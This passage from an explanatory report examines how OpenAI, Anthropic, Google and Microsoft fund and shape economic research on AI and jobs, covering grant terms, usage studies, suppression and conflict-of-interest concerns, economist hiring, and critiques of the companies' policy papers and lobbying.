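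The data probably matters more to an established economist than the extra money. Researchers must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they or their assistants do the analysis. OpenAI says it will not share conversations "under any circumstances", so researchers work with approved data that protects users' privacy. They can't check how the company classified the underlying chats, but they may be able to investigate questions they couldn't answer from its published tables.

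The terms promise researchers "independence in study design and analysis", but researchers must share interim findings with OpenAI and coordinate any publication through an agreed review path. OpenAI says this review will ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A company that shares sensitive data has good reason to check for privacy breaches, but "appropriate context" is much broader. If an economist found that firms cut junior hiring after they adopted ChatGPT, OpenAI could reasonably ask for a sentence about other causes, or it could delay the paper until the finding looked less alarming.

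The request for proposals sets no time limit for reviews and leaves unclear whether OpenAI can refuse permission. The terms are preliminary, so the signed contracts may be clearer. Setting a deadline for comments and allowing refusal only on privacy or legal grounds would remove most of the doubt. The minimum output is also low, since a project can satisfy the terms with a memo that need not be public.

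The Exchange has strengths that Anthropic's early grants lacked. OpenAI publishes the recipients' names, so outsiders can later check which projects led to papers. The first group, posted in August, has 14 projects, with economists such as Edward Miguel of Berkeley and Anders Humlum of Chicago. Some of the suggested questions could produce unwelcome answers for OpenAI, including who is not benefiting from AI and whether firms are becoming dependent on AI suppliers. A six-month project that started in August would finish in early 2027, so it is too soon to judge the results.

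### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft opened its AI Economy Institute (AIEI) in 2025. Microsoft's *AIEI's Inaugural cohort* calls it a corporate "think tank" for research on work, education and productivity. The institute picks groups of outside researchers around a theme, and the first two groups studied how people prepare for work. Microsoft's *Education in the AI Economy* introduced the second group in the fall of 2025, with projects on community colleges, teacher training and whether European apprenticeships could work for American office jobs. That group included Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the Stanford payroll study.

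The third group, from 2026, has 23 researchers and studies "frontier firms", the companies furthest along in reorganizing themselves around AI. They will examine how these firms change job design and demand for skills, and whether the benefits spread to other firms and regions. According to Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*, the institute has received more than 800 proposals since it began. Researchers work independently and their conclusions are their own, according to a copy of the institute's third call on the grants site Granted AI. Microsoft does not state how much it pays the researchers in its announcements of the second and third groups.

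The choice of firms will affect what these studies can find. Companies that lead in AI may be growing because they are well run, and growing companies tend to hire. Research that looked only at them could miss job cuts at competitors that lost business.

Google began funding related research earlier, in 2023, through its Digital Futures Project. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) announced another $15 million for think tanks and universities, bringing the total to more than $35 million. The money also covers security and energy, so only part of it goes to research on work.

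Google's closest equivalent to the Exchange is a group of eight scholars. Google's *AI and economy researchers* says that each receives $100,000 in unrestricted funding, along with computing resources and early access to advanced models. The funding is more than OpenAI gives for a six-month project, and "unrestricted" suggests the researchers have more freedom in spending it. Google also hosts the MIT labor economist David Autor for a three-year fellowship, according to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*. Three years is long enough to follow how workers' skills and wages change.

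Google presented much of this work in Washington on April 14, 2026, at a forum it held with MIT FutureTech, a research group. Like OpenAI, Google paired its research with training. Its *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* describes plans to teach AI skills to 40,000 current and future manufacturing workers and to get 100 companies to create apprenticeships. Google also endorsed several bills to measure AI's economic effects and prepare workers, a more modest agenda than the new taxes and wealth fund OpenAI proposed.

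In July 2026 Google published its own usage study, ATLAS, based on 15 million interactions with its AI products. Iscenko and Strand (2026) report in *Understanding the AI economy* that people used AI in 68% of occupations, but for only about 21% of the tasks in a typical job. Fewer than 10% of work interactions fully automated a task. This figure can't be compared with the 43% in the first Anthropic Economic Index, because the companies measured automation differently and have different customers. More than 86% of the interactions in ATLAS took place outside work, compared with about two-thirds of messages in OpenAI's consumer study.

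ATLAS also leaves out Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for businesses, and agentic coding, in which AI writes and runs software with little supervision. Iscenko and Strand acknowledge these gaps. Full automation is likely in both areas, so the 10% figure may understate full automation among Google's customers.

The companies' programs draw on some of the same people. Avinash Collis and Daniel Björkegren appear on both Google's and OpenAI's lists, and Brian Jabarian on both Google's and Microsoft's. American Compass, whose proposal for trainee grants Anthropic published in October 2025, is among Google's new grantees. OpenAI's Workforce Blueprint cited an "independent" estimate by Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that AI was worth nearly $100 billion a year to consumers, and Collis now works part-time with OpenAI's research team. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong or that funding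 influenced it. But studies backed by different companies don't independently confirm a conclusion if the same economists wrote them.

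## Why skeptics distrust economic research and policy ideas from AI companies

Critics accuse AI companies of both hiding and exaggerating bad news about jobs. OpenAI has mostly been accused of hiding it, and Anthropic of exaggerating it. Other critics don't dispute any particular finding but worry that company money steers economists toward certain questions, or that papers proposing generous policies take the place of laws the companies would have to obey. A company could be guilty of one of these without the others, so each charge needs its own evidence.

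### OpenAI's economists and the charge of suppression

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. The passage quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* attributes the claim to four anonymous sources. They said this hesitancy had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. He reportedly wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI.

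Some retellings go further, such as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which says Cunningham wrote that the team was "pretty much" functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm. But an economist might feel a tension even on a team that still publishes honest work. WIRED's account of the message came from unnamed people, and Cunningham declined to comment. No withheld paper appears to have become public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed a sound finding or rejected a weak one.

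OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. In an internal memo obtained by WIRED, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the leading company putting AI into the world, should also "build the solutions". This does not answer the complaint, since OpenAI could build solutions and still publish the findings that show why people need them. Researchers who have to offer a solution to every problem may also take longer to report problems that have no solution.

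Gizmodo adds that Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, reported to Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs. An economist whose boss is responsible for winning over governments has a reason to hesitate before publishing results that could hurt the company, even if the boss never edits a draft.

Some evidence weighs against a general policy of suppression. Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's Workforce Blueprint warned that graduates might struggle to start their careers, though it based that warning on Stanford's payroll study. OpenAI's own contribution, its GDPval comparison of AI with professionals, is worrying for workers but also good advertising. The evidence against suppression would be stronger if OpenAI published findings from its own records that customers were cutting jobs.

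Two people have made related complaints under their own names. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote in 2024 that the constraints on publishing had "become too much", though he was not referring specifically to economic findings. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former university president, said academics who had joined tech companies had sent him policy papers their employers would not let them publish, though he did not name the companies. Carson chairs a political group backed by Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source on its rivals.

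### How much a conflict of interest costs

Even honest research loses influence if readers think the sponsor could have stopped it. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this loss in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. In fall 2023, they surveyed leading economists, a broader group of academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them. They then learned about a possible conflict of interest, which varied at random, and said how it changed their trust. The researchers converted the answers into percentages, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% drop and "seriously" less as 50%.

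| What readers learned about the study | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| An interested company gave the author a research grant | −34% |
| It used a company's private data | −20% |
| It used a company's private data and favored that industry | −27% |
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived that right | +12% |

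A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, while a fee of $1 million reduced it by only 44%. Anthropic's first grants would therefore probably have drawn suspicion even though they were small.

Trust fell by 28% on average, but this understates the loss in a paper's value, because readers who already expect some papers to have conflicts start out a little distrustful. The loss relative to a conflict-free paper is *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the drop in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict. The team found potential conflicts in 39% of recent papers in the *American Economic Review*. With *r* at 0.28 and *λ* at 0.39, a paper with a conflict is worth about 39% less than one without.

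The study has some weaknesses. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the broader group responded, and all respondents knew the survey was about conflicts of interest. People who rate their trust in a finding, learn of a conflict and then rate their trust again may feel they ought to lower their rating. In January 2026 the team registered a plan with the AEA RCT Registry for an additional test that compares separate groups.

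None of the survey's examples involved an AI company, and a survey of readers can't show whether research funded by Anthropic or OpenAI is biased. It does suggest that the review path in OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange makes readers trust the resulting research much less.

The researchers also reviewed evidence from medicine, which comes closer to measuring bias. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times more likely than others to report significant results that benefited the sponsor. In observational studies, where researchers analyze what happened without assigning treatments, the odds were 22.4 times higher. The gap was much smaller in randomized trials. If economics works similarly, Anthropic's shift toward large randomized trials is a real safeguard, and the companies' studies of their own usage data need the most outside checking.

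### Hiring and the choice of questions

Companies can also influence economics without interfering with any result. Stephen Kinsella, an economist at the University of Limerick, argues that academic attention is scarce and that AI companies can attract it with money, prestige and interesting problems. In Tax Research UK's summary, economists would drift toward AI without any censorship and study subjects such as inequality, health and migration less. Kinsella compares the companies with the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which funded unorthodox economists after the 2008 crisis but did not transform the field. He thinks AI money could have more influence because the companies are building institutions as well as paying individuals. He asks who will then "fund the heretics", although he expects challengers to emerge eventually from the neglected questions.

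AI companies have been hiring economists as well as giving them grants. In 2026 Google hired Alex Imas from the University of Chicago, while Anthropic hired Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. All three are on leave from their universities. Korinek had been an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He is now Anthropic's head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, according to UVA Darden (2026). Economists now know that a seat on the council can lead to a job, though this doesn't discredit the advice Korinek gave earlier.

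Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says that trustees own no shares in the company and receive pay only for their time and service. He therefore has formal power that the council lacks, and less financial reason to please the company than an employee with stock options. But he will also advise on Anthropic's economic research, so he will help with some of the work that the Trust is supposed to oversee.

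Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Tiku that the prospect of a job can narrow research before anyone applies. He said most people on his old floor at MIT had "some potential idea in their mind" of working for Anthropic one day. Casper has vowed never to work for a big tech company, but he would accept AI companies' money through a third party.

The companies reply that society needs more evidence and that they can help supply it. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization studying AI's effect on workers, partly agrees. She expects the new hires to push Anthropic and Google to release more data. But she told Tiku that few experts both know the technology well and have the public's trust, so it would be a loss if these economists could no longer speak freely.

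Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, said AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which AI automates every worker and pay less attention to whether it makes jobs worse or gives employers an excuse to reorganize them. She also said that usage data is no substitute for watching a company redesign its work.

Kinsella's argument is plausible but hard to test. Economists would be studying AI more in 2026 even if no company paid them, because AI has become more important. Some of OpenAI's suggested questions are also awkward for the company. A subject missing from the companies' lists year after year would be better evidence of influence. For example, none of Anthropic's five funding priorities is about competition among AI companies.

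### Policy papers and binding rules

When OpenAI published its industrial policy paper in April 2026, some critics focused less on its ideas than on what the company was doing elsewhere. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said that changes this large would need enormous political effort and would not simply emerge from a conversation. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Goldman (2026) reports that he called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". A company can win praise for supporting a wealth fund that is still a distant prospect while it fights a modest bill that might pass soon.

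The main evidence for this charge is OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits of the most advanced models, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The governor vetoed it. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI's new paper also recommends audits and incident reporting. He concedes that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state making the rules. That is a reasonable defense, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI were pushing an equally strict federal bill.

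Nemitz (2026), a former senior official at the European Commission, makes a similar case in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*. He cites an investigation in which two campaign groups found that OpenAI and other companies had helped weaken the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He also objects to the comparison with the New Deal in OpenAI's paper. The New Deal placed legal obligations on employers, but he writes that OpenAI's proposals are largely non-binding.

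Some reactions were more favorable. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called OpenAI's paper a real improvement on its earlier documents and praised its ideas on auditing. But he wanted OpenAI's leaders to stop attacking politicians who were pushing the same policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that opposed Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Calvin had already accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate his organization.

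Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had already heard most of the paper's ideas at nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. She thought they were sound but lacked mechanisms for carrying them out. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously because governments had fallen behind, as long as OpenAI, which had started the discussion, did not also have the final say.

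The lobbying record is good evidence that OpenAI's support for oversight has limits. It is weaker evidence about the company's economic proposals, because none of these critics cites a case of OpenAI lobbying against a wealth fund or a tax on capital. Leicht suggests that the industry should use its political money and lobbying skills to advance these policies. That would require OpenAI to spend money and effort on them, while the paper commits it to very little.

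### Alarm as a lobbying strategy

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry bends rules or public debate to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

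Regulation can favor large companies because some compliance costs are the same for companies of any size. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million spends half. A large company might therefore frighten legislators into passing rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford.

Amodei replied that hurting startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer to Sacks's version of the argument, at least for this law.

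Sacks was mainly talking about safety rules, but skeptics also accuse AI companies of spreading alarm about jobs, because people who believe AI will replace half of junior office workers will also think it is powerful. Amodei's forecast of such losses did go well beyond Anthropic's data. But a company that only wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to let McCrory, its head of economics, publish his much calmer view.

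A skeptic can attribute almost anything the companies publish to their interests, because alarming results advertise the product and reassuring ones discourage regulation. That is a good reason to check both kinds of result against outside data, but no one can tell from the motive alone which of them is wrong.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) developed a list of 27 ways companies can capture regulation, including lobbying, hiring former officials and funding research. They applied it to 100 news articles, 25 they had collected themselves and 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people labeled each article separately and then settled their disagreements. The team found 249 instances of capture, and only 11 articles had none.

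The labels required a lot of judgment. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters sample.

Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether any of these activities changed regulation. The articles also predate the Economic Futures Program. The list includes any funding of research or education, so Anthropic's grants would count as a mechanism of capture even if every recipient published findings damaging to the company. The list is more useful as a guide to what to investigate than as proof that a particular program is corrupt.

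### Who gains from the companies' proposals

Another way to test these suspicions is to ask what each proposal would do to the company's own finances.

| Proposal | Company | Likely effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits or more energy infrastructure | Anthropic, OpenAI | Gains, because expansion becomes cheaper |
| Public support for AI access and training | OpenAI | Gains customers |
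| Accounts that can hold shares in AI companies | Anthropic | Gains new investors |
| Public wealth fund | OpenAI | Gains if the government buys shares; loses if companies must donate them |
| Wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits | Anthropic, OpenAI | Little direct effect, unless new taxes pay for them |
| Compulsory reporting on AI use | Anthropic | Small cost, and less than for rivals that publish little |
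| Higher taxes on capital and corporate income | OpenAI | Loses profit |
| Token or compute taxes | Anthropic, as options | Loses sales or pays more for computing |
| Limits on how fast firms replace workers | Anthropic | Loses sales |

Anthropic and OpenAI both propose some policies that would cost them money, but the more a policy would cost them, the less firmly they commit to it. Anthropic has lobbied for faster permits but lists token taxes only as a possibility, and OpenAI calls its tax ideas exploratory. The clearest exception is Anthropic's support for limits on replacing workers, though that support is vague.

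Salvaggio also sees a political benefit for the AI industry in the wealth fund. If every citizen owned a share of the industry, voters would have a reason to oppose anything that reduced its profits. This could also apply to Anthropic's capital accounts, although a fund spread across the whole economy would give voters much less reason to protect AI profits than one concentrated in AI.

### Research without company money or data

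Independent funders could avoid some of these problems. Schmidt Sciences offers early-career researchers up to $200,000 to study AI in the workplace, and made worker displacement one of its two priorities for 2026. Its earlier awards include a study that links employer and employee records. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that funds academic research on inequality, is another possible source.

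Without data from AI companies, researchers can still use payroll records to see whether firms are hiring fewer young people, or run field experiments that give an AI tool to some teams and not others. But neither method shows what people across the economy are asking AI to do, and even the Stanford payroll study had to use Anthropic's figures for that. Independent funding for the analysis doesn't solve this problem, because a funder can't make a company open its records.

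Philanthropic grants are also smaller and not always independent of the industry. The minimum for direct support from Anthropic's $200 million fund is five times the largest Schmidt award. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, used to run Google. Ioana Marinescu, one of the program's partners, is a founding member of Anthropic's council. These links are much weaker than a company's power to review a paper, but they show how few people in this field have no connection to the companies.

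On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and could cause "large-scale job displacement". Two days later the statement had almost 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the four organizers: Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham. Korinek was on Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham, who had left OpenAI over its research, was now working at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

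Executives also signed it, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jeff Dean of Google and Sarah Friar of OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Their signatures are evidence against the view that the companies always hide the risk to jobs. Many other signatories had no obvious reason to promote AI. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, had called much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless", though Fortune (2026) reported that recent advances had made him more worried about disruption in the near term. His support makes it harder to dismiss the concern about jobs as Anthropic's marketing.

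ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that the statement is only four sentences long. It calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer AI toward complementing people, but it doesn't name a tax, a law or a limit on what companies can sell. Acemoglu, who wants to redirect the technology, could therefore sign the same text as executives whose companies sell it.
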